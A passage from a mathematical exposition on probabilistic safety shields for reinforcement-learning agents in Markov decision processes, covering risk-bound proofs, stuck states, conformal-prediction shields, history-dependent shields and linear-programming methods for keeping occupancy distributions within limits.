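This isn't yet an induction step, because the left side contains $v_k$ and the right side contains $g$. To close the gap, we need $g(\tilde d_{t+1})$ to be at least as large as the sum on the left. A state with an allowed action counts fully in $g$ and at most fully in the sum. An unsafe state counts for nothing in either. A stuck state is the problem, because it counts for nothing in $g$ but may have a high $v_k$. The assumption that the agent never reaches a stuck state removes this case, and so

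$$g(\tilde d_{t+1}) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)\, g(\tilde d_t).$$

The start state has an allowed action, so $g(\tilde d_0) = 1$, and by induction $g(\tilde d_n) \ge (1-\lambda)^n$. All the mass in $g$ is on safe states, so the mass on $U$ is at most $1 - (1-\lambda)^n$.

For the driver who goes fast in the centre and corrects at the edge, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, the three quantities are:

| $t$ | $(1-\lambda)\,g(\tilde d_{t-1})$ | Expected $v_1$ at timestep $t$ | $g(\tilde d_t)$ |
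|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9000 | 0.9375 | 0.9500 |
| 2 | 0.8550 | 0.8894 | 0.9025 |
| 3 | 0.8123 | 0.8448 | 0.8574 |

Each row increases from left to right, as the proof requires. Both comparisons loosen the bound slightly, and the slack builds up over the steps.

The paper states the theorem for a fixed rule that maps states to actions, but the proof allows a different rule at every timestep. The bound therefore also holds for shielded agents that randomise or have memory, by the matching theorem of Derman and Strauch applied to the model with absorbing unsafe states.

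### Why the bound can't be lower

Scarbro and colleagues show that no smaller bound holds for all models. Their example has one safe state and one unsafe state. From the safe state, the agent can stay safe with certainty, or it can take a risky action that leads to the unsafe state with probability $\lambda$. The estimated risk of this action is $\lambda$ for every lookahead, because the estimate assumes the agent will behave perfectly from then on, so the shield allows it. An agent that takes the risky action at every step stays safe for $n$ steps with probability exactly $(1-\lambda)^n$.

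The example depends on the perfectly safe alternative. If the risky action were the only one, its estimated risk under a lookahead of $k$ would be $1 - (1-\lambda)^{k+1}$, and the shield would block it for any $k \ge 1$.

### A shorter proof

There is a quicker route, which the paper doesn't take. If an action leads straight into $U$, the estimate counts that outcome with its full probability, because $r_k$ is 1 on unsafe states. All the other terms in the sum are non-negative. So for every allowed action,

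$$\sum_{s' \in U} P(s,a,s') \;\le\; \sigma_k(s,a) \;\le\; \lambda.$$

The shield limits the chance of entering $U$ on the next step to $\lambda$, so the theorem follows from the induction in the previous section, with weight 1 on every safe state and $c = 1-\lambda$.

The paper calls it somewhat counterintuitive that the lookahead does not appear in the bound. The shorter proof makes the reason easier to see. With $k = 0$, the estimated risk is the chance of entering $U$ on the next step, and limiting that chance is enough for the bound. A longer lookahead never lowers an estimate, so for the same $\lambda$ it can only block additional actions. Every policy that obeys the shield with a longer lookahead therefore also obeys the one with $k = 0$.

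A longer lookahead can make the guarantee worse if the designer has to raise $\lambda$ to keep an action allowed. At the edge, the vehicle has an allowed action only if $\lambda$ is at least 0.05 for $k = 0$ and at least 0.0675 for $k = 1$. With these minimum values, both shields allow the same three actions, but the 30-step bound rises from 0.785, which is the exact worst case, to 0.877.

The longer proof does yield one thing that the shorter one doesn't. Its first inequality, combined with the induction up to timestep $n-1$, gives

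$$\sum_s \tilde d_n(s)\,v_k(s) \;\ge\; (1-\lambda)^n.$$

The left side is the probability that the agent stays safe for $n$ steps under the shield and then for $k$ more steps under the safest policy. The lookahead therefore lets the bound cover a handover to a careful backup controller without becoming looser. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, the risk bound of 0.271 covers three shielded steps and then one step under the safest policy. The exact risk over those four steps is about 0.155 for the fast driver.

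Building the shield requires the transition probabilities, so for a small model the backward recursion can give the exact worst case instead of the bound. The bound is more useful before the model is final, or when the program computes the shield during operation and only for the states the agent visits.

### Stuck states

If the vehicle's threshold is lowered to 0.065 with $k = 1$, the shield still allows both actions in the centre, but the edge becomes a stuck state because even correcting has an estimated risk of 0.0675. A driver who always goes slow in the centre reaches the edge within three steps with probability 0.271.

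If the stuck vehicle can stop at the edge and stay there safely, its risk from then on is zero, and the shorter proof still works. The bound over three steps is $1 - 0.935^3$, or about 0.183. The exact worst case is 0.1095, for a driver who goes fast until the vehicle gets stuck or leaves the road. So the theorem doesn't need its assumption about stuck states if the agent halts safely in them. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a system would stop or hand over to a human at that point, but their theorem doesn't use this.

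The bound fails if the vehicle can't stop and the driver continues at the edge. Going fast in the centre and continuing at the edge carries a three-step risk of about 0.223. An aircraft in the air can't stop as simply as a taxiing aircraft, which can brake.

A third possibility is a fallback action. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a shield with an absolute threshold, but in a stuck state it allows every action whose estimated safety is within a margin $\kappa$ of the best available. They warn that a shielded agent may reach states where their guarantee does not hold. With a small margin, the vehicle would have to choose "correct" at the edge. This preserves the bound of 0.183, because "correct" has a risk of only 0.05 on the next step, below the threshold of 0.065. With a margin of 0.16,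 the shield would also allow "continue", and the bound would fail. In general, a fallback preserves the bound if its chance of entering $U$ on the next step is at most $\lambda$, even if its estimated risk over several steps is higher.

Scarbro and colleagues show that there is no general upper limit below 1 on the probability that a shielded agent gets stuck. In an example they call "entrapment", only the starting state has an allowed action, and that action leads to a stuck state with a probability that can be set arbitrarily close to 1.

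In a small version with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, the agent starts in state A. Its only action there moves it to B with probability 0.99 and otherwise leaves it in A. In B, its only action leads to $U$ with probability 0.101 and otherwise to a safe parking place. The estimated risk in A is 0.99 × 0.101 = 0.09999, just under the threshold, so the shield allows the move. The estimate in B is 0.101, just over the threshold, so the shield blocks the only action. The agent therefore gets stuck after one step with probability 0.99. The shield allows the move to B because the estimate in A averages over the next states, and the 1% chance of staying in A is enough to bring that average below the threshold.

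A slightly higher threshold or a longer lookahead removes this trap, as Scarbro and colleagues also report for their own example. With $\lambda = 0.101$, the shield allows the action in B. With $k = 2$ and the original threshold, the estimate in A rises to about 0.101, so the shield blocks the agent at the start, before it can enter B. However, blocking the agent at the start violates the theorem's other assumption.

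For the vehicle, a longer lookahead has the opposite effect. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the edge has an allowed action up to $k = 5$ and becomes a stuck state at $k = 6$. With a long enough lookahead, the shield would block every action in both safe states, because even the cautious vehicle eventually leaves the road.

An absolute threshold also can't single out the cautious policy. For every lookahead, the estimated risk of going fast in the centre is no higher than that of correcting at the edge. Any threshold that allows the vehicle at least one action at the edge therefore also allows it to go fast in the centre.

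### Slips in the published text

The appendix contains several slips, none of which affects the theorem. Equation 17 puts the transition probabilities out of a state in a row of the matrix, while equation 18 has them in a column. The paper's update rule multiplies a column vector by the matrix from the left, which fits equation 18, so the matrix in equation 17 should be transposed.

In the final derivation, line p6.7 gives $(1-\lambda)^n$ as an upper bound on the mass on $U$. It should be a lower bound on the mass on the safe states. As printed, the line would imply that the risk vanishes over long runs, which is false even for the paper's tightness example. The next line, which gives the theorem's bound, is correct. An earlier sentence in the proof also swaps the two timesteps in the induction step.

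The proof also has a small gap, because it assumes that unsafe states have no allowed action, which the definition of the shield doesn't guarantee. For example, if a vehicle that leaves the road always returned to the centre on the next step, its estimated risk from "off" would be 0 for $k = 1$, and the shield would allow the move. Computing the shield in the model with absorbing unsafe states fixes this, as does leaving unsafe states out of $g$. The shorter proof doesn't have this gap because it uses only transitions out of safe states.

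### When the agent can't see its state

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its state, but the paper is mainly about an agent that has to estimate its state from camera images with a neural network, and a shield that accounts for the network's errors.

This shield uses conformal prediction, a method that turns a classifier's output into a set of possible answers. The standard version measures how much probability the network assigns to the true state on separate calibration images. It then picks a cut-off so that the sets contain the true state for a required share of those images, such as 95%. On new images from the same distribution, the set contains the true state with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. The set may contain only one state if the image is clear, or several if it is ambiguous.

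The shield then allows an action only if the ordinary shield would allow it in every state in the set. If the set contains the true state, any action it allows would also be allowed under perfect perception. The drawback is that the states in a set may have no allowed action in common.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft that must follow the centreline of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot stood in for the aircraft. They divided its distance from the centreline into five ranges and its heading into three, which gives 15 safe states. The agent can go straight, turn left or turn right. In the published model, each command works as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent carries out one of the other two. The team collected 5,500 images and used 60% to train the network, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

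They varied the required coverage of the sets (95%, 99% and 99.5%) and the threshold $\lambda$ (0.3, 0.2 and 0.1), and followed the agent for up to 30 steps. For each combination, they considered a worst-case policy, one that picks an allowed action at random, and one that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk. They used the model checker PRISM to compute the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing the run.

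Higher coverage lowered the probability of failure but made the agent get stuck more often, because the prediction sets were larger. A stricter threshold also led to more stuck runs. With 95% coverage, the chance of getting stuck rose only slightly as the threshold became stricter, while the chance of failure fell. At this coverage, the agent also completed more runs than a baseline whose shield used the network's single best guess instead of a prediction set. At higher coverage, it completed fewer.

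Part of the drop in failures is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a stuck run ends and a stopped aircraft can't leave the taxiway. Whether this counts as success depends on how bad it is to stop, and Scarbro and colleagues' experiment doesn't cover the choice of a fallback.

The baseline never got stuck, because every individual state had at least one allowed action. The stuck runs came from sets of states with no allowed action in common. In the published model, an agent already turned left fails if it turns further left, and the same holds on the right, so neither turn is allowed for a set containing both headings. If a left-heading state in the set is also at the far left, going straight would take the agent off the taxiway, so no action is allowed.

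The theorem doesn't cover this experiment, since the agent may take an action that would be blocked in its true state. Even with perfect perception, the theorem would guarantee little at these settings, because the 30-step bound is about 0.958 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and above 0.998 for the other two thresholds.

The PRISM results also depend on how the model represents the camera. Scarbro and colleagues replaced it with a table that gives, for each true state, how often the network produced each prediction set on the test images. The model therefore draws a new prediction set at every timestep, based only on the current state. On a real taxiway, glare or a worn centreline could cause the same error many times in a row.

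### The calibration problem

The coverage guarantee holds on average over images like those in the calibration set. The shield changes where the agent goes, and therefore which images it sees.

Suppose 90% of the calibration images for the road vehicle show the centre and 10% show the edge. If the sets contain the true state for 99% of the centre images and 59% of the edge images, the average coverage is 95%. For an agent that spends 30% of its time at the edge, the coverage is only 87% with the same network and sets.

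Scarbro and colleagues therefore don't claim a guarantee even for a single step. They propose to collect new images with the shielded agent, recalibrate, and repeat. Each round changes the sets, which changes the shield and the places the agent visits, so the procedure may not converge. They leave the question of convergence, and a bound over a whole run, to future work.

If the calibration problem were solved, the shorter proof would give such a bound. Suppose that at every timestep the sets have coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ on the states that the agent is actually in, that is, on its own occupancy vector at that timestep. Suppose also that the agent halts safely when it gets stuck. Compare it with an imaginary agent that behaves identically until a set first misses the true state, and obeys the perfect-perception shield from then on. The imaginary agent's risk is at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$.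 The two runs can differ only if a set misses the true state within $n$ steps, which has probability at most $n\alpha$. The real agent's risk is therefore at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n + n\alpha.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, coverage of 99.5% and five steps, this is about 0.43, of which perception errors contribute only 0.025. Average coverage would be enough if it is averaged over the right distribution at each timestep.

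### Thresholds relative to the safest action

Earlier shields avoided stuck states by comparing each action with the safest one in the same state. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow an action $a$ if

$$\delta\,\sigma(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} \sigma(s,a'),$$

where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. The safest action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck. For the vehicle with $k = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the shield allows only slow in the centre and correct at the edge. This is exactly the cautious policy, which no absolute threshold could single out.

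The drawback is that the shield permits more risk in more dangerous states. If the safest action has a risk of 0.4, the same shield allows an action with a risk of 0.8. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may still violate the safety requirement with high probability. They mention an absolute threshold as a way to guarantee safety, but note that it could leave the agent without any action or restrict it too much.

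In the paper's Pac-Man experiments, a shield with a ten-step horizon raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded, which left him with only bad moves.

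*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) presents a variant that compares probabilities of staying safe rather than of failing. It allows an action if the probability of avoiding $U$ after it is at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the best achievable probability, so a larger $\lambda$ makes the shield stricter. The two versions can rank actions differently. For the vehicle with $k = 1$, going fast in the centre multiplies the lowest possible risk by 12.5, while continuing at the edge multiplies it by 3.3, so the rule of Jansen and colleagues blocks "fast" first. The variant blocks "continue" first, because going fast keeps 94% of the best probability of staying safe and continuing keeps 83%.

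The variant also has a global guarantee if its lookahead is unlimited, by the induction in the previous section. Let $v(s)$ be the highest probability of avoiding $U$ forever from $s$. The shield's rule is then the condition on the weights with $c = \lambda$, so the agent stays safe for $n$ steps with probability at least $\lambda^n v(s_0)$. There are no stuck states, so the guarantee needs no assumption about them. For the road with a parking place, $v$ is 13/18 in the centre, and the lower bound is $\lambda^n \times 13/18$. On the original road, every vehicle eventually leaves, so $v$ and the lower bound are 0 everywhere.

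### Shields that account for the whole run

All the shields so far allow or block an action based only on the current state, so they can allow a dangerous policy and block a safer one. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, the shield allows the driver who goes fast and corrects, whose three-step risk is 0.1426. It blocks the driver who goes slow and continues, whose risk is only 0.048 because this driver is rarely at the edge.

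*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that may use the whole history, including the action probabilities the agent chose at earlier steps. The paper sets a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

An example in the paper shows why the history matters. An agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can accept a 10% risk or avoid it, and the third has an unavoidable risk of 10%. If the limit on total risk is 20%, the agent may accept one of the optional risks, which brings the total to 19%, but not both, which would bring it to 27.1%. The shield can therefore allow the risk in the second state only if the agent avoided the one in the first.

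Ideally, a shield would make every policy safe and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield with both properties. Their proof uses a model with five states, in which a fair coin sends the agent to a left or a right state, each with a safe action and an action that certainly fails. Suppose the limit is 50%, so a policy may fail on one side but not both. If the agent is on the left and picks the failing action, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done on the right. The shield can't observe that, because the agent never went there.

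So a shield has to make an assumption about the paths that the agent didn't take. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the safest behaviour on those paths, and a pessimistic one, which assumes the most dangerous. The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk the agent has added compared with the safest policy, weighting each step by the probability of the history up to that point. It never blocks a safe policy but can let an unsafe one through. The pessimistic shield is always safe but blocks many safe policies. If the agent in the three-state example tosses a fair coin in the first state to decide whether to accept the risk, only the optimistic shield allows it.

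Heck and colleagues call some of the shields between these two extremes saturated. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any more choices would make it unsafe. In the coin example, one saturated shield allows the failing action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. To approach a saturated shield in practice, they start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through logs of what an agent tried to do. They add each choice as an exception if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit.

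Their experiments include a device that must serve incoming requests before its battery runs out. The agent ignores safety, and without a shield it fails with probability 0.479. With a limit of 0.05, the results were:

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the safest actions | 0 | 77.1% |
| Fixed margin over the safest action | 0.479 | 100% |
| Built from logs | 0.050 | 84.8% |
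| Built during operation | 0.047 | 83.9% |
| Built from logs, without memory | 0.044 | 84.4% |

The shield with a fixed margin, a variant of the relative shield, blocked nothing here and did not come close to meeting the limit. The last row shows that memory isn't always necessary. But in a corridor with a pit and a limit of 0.1, the shield with memory allowed the same type of agent 20.2% of its actions, while the shield without memory allowed 2%.

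A shield built during operation may add new exceptions only between runs. If it added them during a run, the agent in the coin example would gain permission to fail on whichever side it went to. Each update would pass the safety check on its own, but the agent would fail in every run.

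## Keeping the vector itself within limits

A shield limits one agent's risk over a whole trip. A fleet operator may have a different requirement, such as never having more than 10% of the vehicles in a certain zone. This is a limit on the occupancy vector at each timestep. If $H$ is the set of permitted vectors, distributional safety requires $d_t$ to be in $H$ at every timestep, either up to a horizon $n$ or forever. Linear inequalities such as $d_t(\text{off}) \le 0.03$ usually define $H$.

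### When a limit on the vector is the right requirement

Some harms depend on how much of something is in one place at the same time. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a drug in the body. An MDP can describe the random route of a single molecule, but the measurable quantity is the concentration in each part of the body. Gao, Abate and colleagues, in *Distributional Reachability for Markov Decision Processes*, study a model of this kind with two thresholds for the share of the drug at the place where the body uses it. Below 0.13 the drug doesn't work, and above 0.20 it is toxic, regardless of which molecules make up that share. Akshay and colleagues point out that PCTL*, a standard language for requirements on paths, can't express such limits.

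Which vehicles make up the share can matter a great deal. Suppose a policy keeps exactly 3% of the fleet off the road. Half of those vehicles return at each step, so another 1.5% of the fleet must leave the road to replace them, and over 100 steps each vehicle leaves about 1.5 times on average. If vehicles off the road could never return, the same 3% could stay there throughout, and the other 97% would never leave the road. A limit of 3% on the vector permits both cases. A limit of 3% on the path risk is stricter, as the earlier ordering of the risk figures implies. A limit on the vector therefore suits crowding, where harm depends on the number present, and a path limit suits accidents, where each entry causes harm.

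The vector also gives only the expected share. If each of 1,000 independent vehicles is in a zone with probability 0.1, the expected share is 10%, but more than 100 vehicles are there in about 47% of runs. Lowering the probability to 0.07 puts the 100-vehicle limit 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. Small fleets need a much wider margin. With 20 vehicles, each in the zone with probability 0.1, more than two are there in about 32% of runs.

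These figures assume that the vehicles randomise separately. Suppose every vehicle starts in the centre and goes fast with probability 0.6. If each vehicle makes its own random choice, about 3% of a large fleet is off the road one step later. If the operator makes one random choice for the whole fleet, the share is about 5% in 60% of runs and zero in the rest. The expected share is 3% in both cases, but the shared choice breaks a 3% limit in 60% of runs.

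### A linear program for a finite horizon

To find a policy that keeps the vector within limits, the obvious unknowns are the vectors $d_t$ and the action probabilities $\pi_t(a \mid s)$. The update rule multiplies the two together, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. The products themselves, $x_t(s,a) = d_t(s)\,\pi_t(a \mid s)$, are better unknowns, because everything is linear in them. With a reward $r(s,a)$ for each action and a limit of the form $\sum_s h(s)\,d_t(s) \le b$, the problem becomes a linear program:

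$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{t,s,a} r(s,a)\,x_t(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x_0(s,a) = d_0(s),\\
& \sum_a x_{t+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} x_t(s,a)\,P(s,a,s'),\\
& \sum_{s,a} h(s)\,x_t(s,a) \le b, \qquad x_t(s,a) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The first two constraints are flow constraints. They say that the mass leaving a state at each timestep equals the mass that arrived there. There can be any number of limits, and they can differ between timesteps. The solution gives the policy by division:

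$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{x_t(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x_t(s,a')}.$$

As in the matching theorem, any choice of action works where the denominator is 0. The theorem also implies that no policy with memory can do better, and that if the program has no solution, no policy of any kind meets the limits. For example, a limit of 5% on the edge at timestep 1 cannot be met when starting in the centre, because even going slow puts 10% there.

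Suppose the vehicle may be off the road with probability at most 0.03 at timestep 1. Going fast has a risk of 0.05, so the vehicle may go fast with probability up to 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. A deterministic policy would have to go slow and leave most of the allowance unused.

Now apply the same limit at timesteps 1 and 2, and maximise the expected number of times the vehicle goes fast in the centre. Let $p$ be the probability of going fast at timestep 0, and $f$ the probability of being in the centre at timestep 1 and going fast there. Correcting at the edge is always best, so the limits become

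$$0.05\,p \le 0.03, \qquad 0.005 + 0.0325\,p + 0.05\,f \le 0.03.$$

The largest value of $p + f$ is 0.71, at $p = 0.6$ and $f = 0.11$:

| Timestep | Centre | Edge | Off | Probability of going fast in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.11/0.78 ≈ 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.161 | 0.03 | – |

A policy that goes fast with the same probability at both timesteps reaches only 0.62. A deterministic policy can't go fast at all, because one fast step at either timestep puts 5% off the road. But the optimal policy doesn't have to randomise often. A linear program that has an optimum has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the policy randomises in at most as many pairs of state and timestep as there are limits, in this case two.

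The optimal policy leaves the road at least once within the two steps with probability 0.045, although the probability of being off the road at any one timestep never exceeds 0.03. If individual risk matters too, we can add the "has been unsafe" flag to the state and limit both probabilities in the same program. With a path limit of 0.04, the optimum moves to $p = 0.4$ and $f = 0.24$, and the expected number of fast steps drops from 0.71 to 0.64.

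A fleet can easily carry out the resulting policy. Each vehicle needs only its own position, the timestep and a source of random numbers, and the vehicles don't need to communicate. The program is also small, with one unknown for each combination of timestep, state and action, or about 500 for the vehicle over 100 steps.

Gao and colleagues use such a program for reach-avoid problems, where the agent should be in a target set at the last timestep without having entered a forbidden set. They present the optimum as the highest possible probability of success, but their program requires the forbidden set to have zero mass at every timestep, so it allows only policies that never enter that set. For the vehicle, let the target be the centre at timestep 2 and the forbidden set be "off". The program has no solution, because some vehicles reach the edge at timestep 1 and every action there risks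 entering "off", but the cautious vehicle succeeds with probability 0.87. Making "off" absorbing and dropping the zero-mass constraint gives the right answer.

### From a horizon to all time

A plan for $n$ steps can end in a vector from which the next step must break the limit. If 70% of a fleet is at the edge and the rest is in the centre, none of it is off the road, but at least 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5% will be after the next step. To satisfy a 3% limit at every future step, the vector has to stay in a smaller set than $H$.

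Gao and colleagues call a set of vectors controlled invariant if, from every vector in it, some policy leads to a vector in the set after one step. We can find the largest such set inside $H$ by starting with $H$ and repeatedly removing every vector from which no policy can reach the current set in one step. If $H$ is closed, the vectors that survive every round are exactly those from which some policy can keep the vector in $H$ forever.

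For the vehicle and the 3% limit, the procedure stops almost at once. The lowest possible share off the road after one step is $0.05\,d(\text{edge}) + 0.5\,d(\text{off})$, which is at most 0.03 if

$$d(\text{edge}) + 10\,d(\text{off}) \le 0.6.$$

The first round removes all vectors that violate this inequality. The second round removes nothing, because the cautious policy takes every remaining vector to one that also remains. A fleet within the limit can therefore stay within it forever if and only if the inequality holds. Adding the inequality as a constraint on $d_n$ in the linear program ensures that the plan can be continued within the limit. The two-step plan above already satisfies the inequality, since its final vector gives 0.161 + 0.3 = 0.461.

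In a model with many states, the sets are still polytopes, shapes bounded by finitely many linear inequalities, but the computation needed to find them exactly can grow exponentially with the number of states. Gao and colleagues therefore approximate each set from the inside. They draw random points from a larger region, find the nearest point of the true set to each one by solving a quadratic program, and take the convex hull of the results. If the true set has $N_v$ corners, the hull of $N$ samples equals it with probability at least $1 - N_v\,\alpha^N$ for some $\alpha < 1$. This guarantees convergence, but without a value for $\alpha$ the user can't tell how many samples are enough. The approximation is still safe to use, since it contains no vector outside the exact set.

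The paper also runs the calculation forwards, starting from all vectors and allowing all policies. The sets shrink towards a region that the vectors approach whatever the agent does. The paper states that every sequence of vectors eventually enters this region, but some get ever closer without entering it. If only the cautious policy were allowed, the region would be the single vector (65/76, 10/76, 1/76), which a vehicle's vectors approach but never reach if it starts in the centre.

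### Inductive distributional invariants

Often one set is enough to prove the claim, even if it isn't the largest. Akshay and colleagues call a set $I$ of vectors an inductive distributional invariant for a policy if $d_0$ is in $I$ and the policy takes every vector in $I$ to a vector in $I$. If $I$ also lies inside $H$, then by induction the vector stays in $H$ forever. An invariant can combine several inequalities, whereas the weights used earlier as certificates bound one weighted sum of the entries.

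The method is complete as well as sound. If a policy keeps the vector in $H$, then the set $\{d_0, d_1, d_2, \dots\}$ of vectors that occur is an invariant inside $H$. The policy must depend only on the current vector and the agent's state, but such a policy exists whenever any safe policy does. The matching theorem gives a safe rule based on state and timestep, and if the same vector occurs at two timesteps under that rule, the agent can keep repeating what it did between them. The agent can calculate the vector from the start and the number of steps, so it doesn't have to measure it. However, the invariant is an infinite list of vectors, so the theorem doesn't provide a proof that anyone could write down.

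Some models do have short proofs, such as the three-state example from the section on induction, where C must always have at least 1/4 of the mass. In that example the agent always moves from A to B, although the full model also lets it stay in A. The earlier proof added the claim that A has at most 1/2. Akshay and colleagues instead add the claim that A never has more mass than C. After one step, A has mass $\tfrac12 d(C)$ and C has mass $d(B) + \tfrac12 d(C)$, so the claim remains true. It also implies that A has at most 1/2, and the rest of the proof is the same as before.

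For a stationary policy there is a ready-made invariant. Let $d^*$ be a vector that the policy leaves unchanged. In the 2026 paper, Akshay and colleagues show that if every entry of $d_t$ differs from the same entry of $d^*$ by at most a fraction $\delta$ of it, then the same is true of $d_{t+1}$. A one-sided version is even easier to prove. If $d_0 \le \kappa\, d^*$ in every entry, then

$$d_t = d_0 P_\pi^{\,t} \;\le\; \kappa\, d^* P_\pi^{\,t} = \kappa\, d^*.$$

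For the cautious vehicle, $d^* = (65/76, 10/76, 1/76)$ and the starting vector is (1, 0, 0), so $\kappa = 76/65$ is enough. The probability of being off the road is therefore at most 1/65, or about 0.0154, at every timestep. This bound is close to the long-run probability of about 0.0132.

### An example with a different probability at every step

In the same three-state model, suppose the agent starts in A with probability 3/4 and in B with probability 1/4, and $H$ requires the probability of B to be exactly 1/4 for ever. Everything in B moves on to C, so exactly 1/4 must move from A to B at every step. The mass on A is $\tfrac14 + 2^{-(t+1)}$ at timestep $t$, so the probabilities for an agent in A are:

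| Timestep | Mass on A | Move to B | Stay in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 5/16 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

The probability of staying approaches 0 but never reaches it. (The paper gives the limit as 1, but its formula, $1/(2^{t-1}+1)$ with time counted as here, converges to 0.) No rule based only on the current state can produce these changing probabilities, and a rule based on state and timestep needs a different probability at every step.

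Akshay and colleagues conclude that the example requires infinite memory and ever smaller probabilities. This is too strong if the agent can remember its previous state. Suppose an agent in A stays with probability 2/3 at timestep 0. After that, it stays with probability 1/2 if it was also in A one step ago, and always moves to B if it has just come from C. At timestep $t \ge 1$, the mass that stayed in A is $2^{-t}$ and the mass that has just arrived from C is $\tfrac14 - 2^{-(t+1)}$. Half of the first amount and all of the second move to B, for a total of exactly 1/4. This policy uses three fixed probabilities and finite memory, and the infinite sequence in the table is the matching policy that depends only on state and timestep.

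A rule that depends on the vector is also short. The agent moves from A to B with probability $1/(4\,d(A))$, and the invariant is $d(B) = 1/4$ and $d(A) \ge 1/4$. The second condition keeps the probability at or below 1. It still holds after each step because the next mass on A is $\tfrac12 d(A) + \tfrac18$, which is at least 1/4 whenever $d(A)$ is.

### Why the general problem is so hard

Path safety extends easily to an infinite horizon. When the unsafe states are absorbing, the mass on $U$ never decreases, so its supremum is its limit, which software can compute by solving linear equations. By contrast, the entries of an unmodified occupancy vector can oscillate forever.

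Consider an agent that moves round three rooms. At each step it stays where it is or moves to the next room, with probability 1/2 each. If it starts in the first room, the probability of being there at timestep $t$ is

$$d_t(1) = \frac13 + \frac23 \cdot 2^{-t} \cos(60^\circ \cdot t).$$

Suppose this probability must never fall below 1/3. It is 1 at timestep 0 and 1/2 at timestep 1, but 1/4 at timestep 2, which violates the limit. The swings around 1/3 shrink but never stop, so whether the probability is below 1/3 at a given timestep depends on the sign of the cosine. In this model the signs repeat every six steps. In a larger model, several swings with different angles can add up, and if the angles aren't simple fractions of a full turn, the pattern need not repeat. In that case, finding no violation in a fixed number of timesteps doesn't show that none occurs later.

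Akshay and colleagues quote an earlier theorem that deciding whether one entry of the vector always stays at or below a given rational number is Positivity-hard, even in a Markov chain, where the agent has no choices. This means that an algorithm for deciding it would also solve the Positivity problem, which asks whether the top-left entry of $M^t$ is positive for every $t$, where $M$ is a given matrix. Mathematicians have worked on the Positivity problem intensively for years, and nobody knows whether any algorithm can solve it in general.

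In a finite Markov chain, the vectors converge, or cycle between finitely many limits if the chain is periodic. Verifying a cap is difficult only when one of the limiting values equals the cap. Otherwise, checking a finite number of timesteps is enough, which is why the 3% cap for the cautious vehicle was easy to verify. A designer who can leave a small margin may never meet a hard case, although having to choose the policy as well adds other difficulties.

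The problem also becomes easy if the designer may choose the starting vector and $H$ is a closed polytope. As Akshay and colleagues recount, the 2018 paper by Akshay, Genest and Vyas reduces this version to finding a vector in $H$ that some policy leaves unchanged. Such a vector exists whenever some policy can keep the vector in $H$ forever, which can be shown by averaging that policy's $x_t(s,a)$ over the first $T$ timesteps. The average vector is in $H$ because $H$ is convex. One more step changes it by only $(d_T - d_0)/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows, so in the limit there is an unchanged vector in $H$. A linear program with a single set of unknowns $x(s,a)$ finds both this vector and the policy.

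For the vehicle, the smallest possible share off the road in a vector that stays the same from one timestep to the next is 1/76, or about 1.3%, under the cautious policy. Therefore, whatever the starting vector, no policy can keep the share below 1% forever, even if the policy changes with time.

### Searching for an invariant with a solver

Since no known algorithm decides every case, Akshay and colleagues search for proofs of a particular shape. Their algorithm looks for a policy and an invariant at the same time, where the invariant consists of a fixed number of linear inequalities with unknown coefficients:

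$$a_0 + a_1 d(s_1) + \dots + a_m d(s_m) \ge 0.$$

The user chooses the number of inequalities. In the basic version, the policy is stationary and its action probabilities are also unknown. The algorithm then generates four conditions: the action probabilities are valid, $d_0$ satisfies the inequalities, every vector that satisfies them leads to another that also satisfies them, and every vector that satisfies them is in $H$.

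The last two conditions cover infinitely many vectors, which solvers handle badly. Farkas' lemma avoids this problem. By this lemma, if a list of linear inequalities has a solution, another linear inequality follows from the list exactly when it is a sum of non-negative multiples of the listed ones and a non-negative constant.

For a small case, take the cautious vehicle and the invariant $e \le 0.2$ and $o \le 0.03$, with $e$ and $o$ for the probabilities of edge and off. After one step they become $e' = 0.1 + 0.25e - 0.1o$ and $o' = 0.05e + 0.5o$. The proof that the invariant is inductive consists of two identities:

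$$\begin{aligned}
0.2 - e' &= 0.25\,(0.2 - e) + 0.1\,o + 0.05,\\
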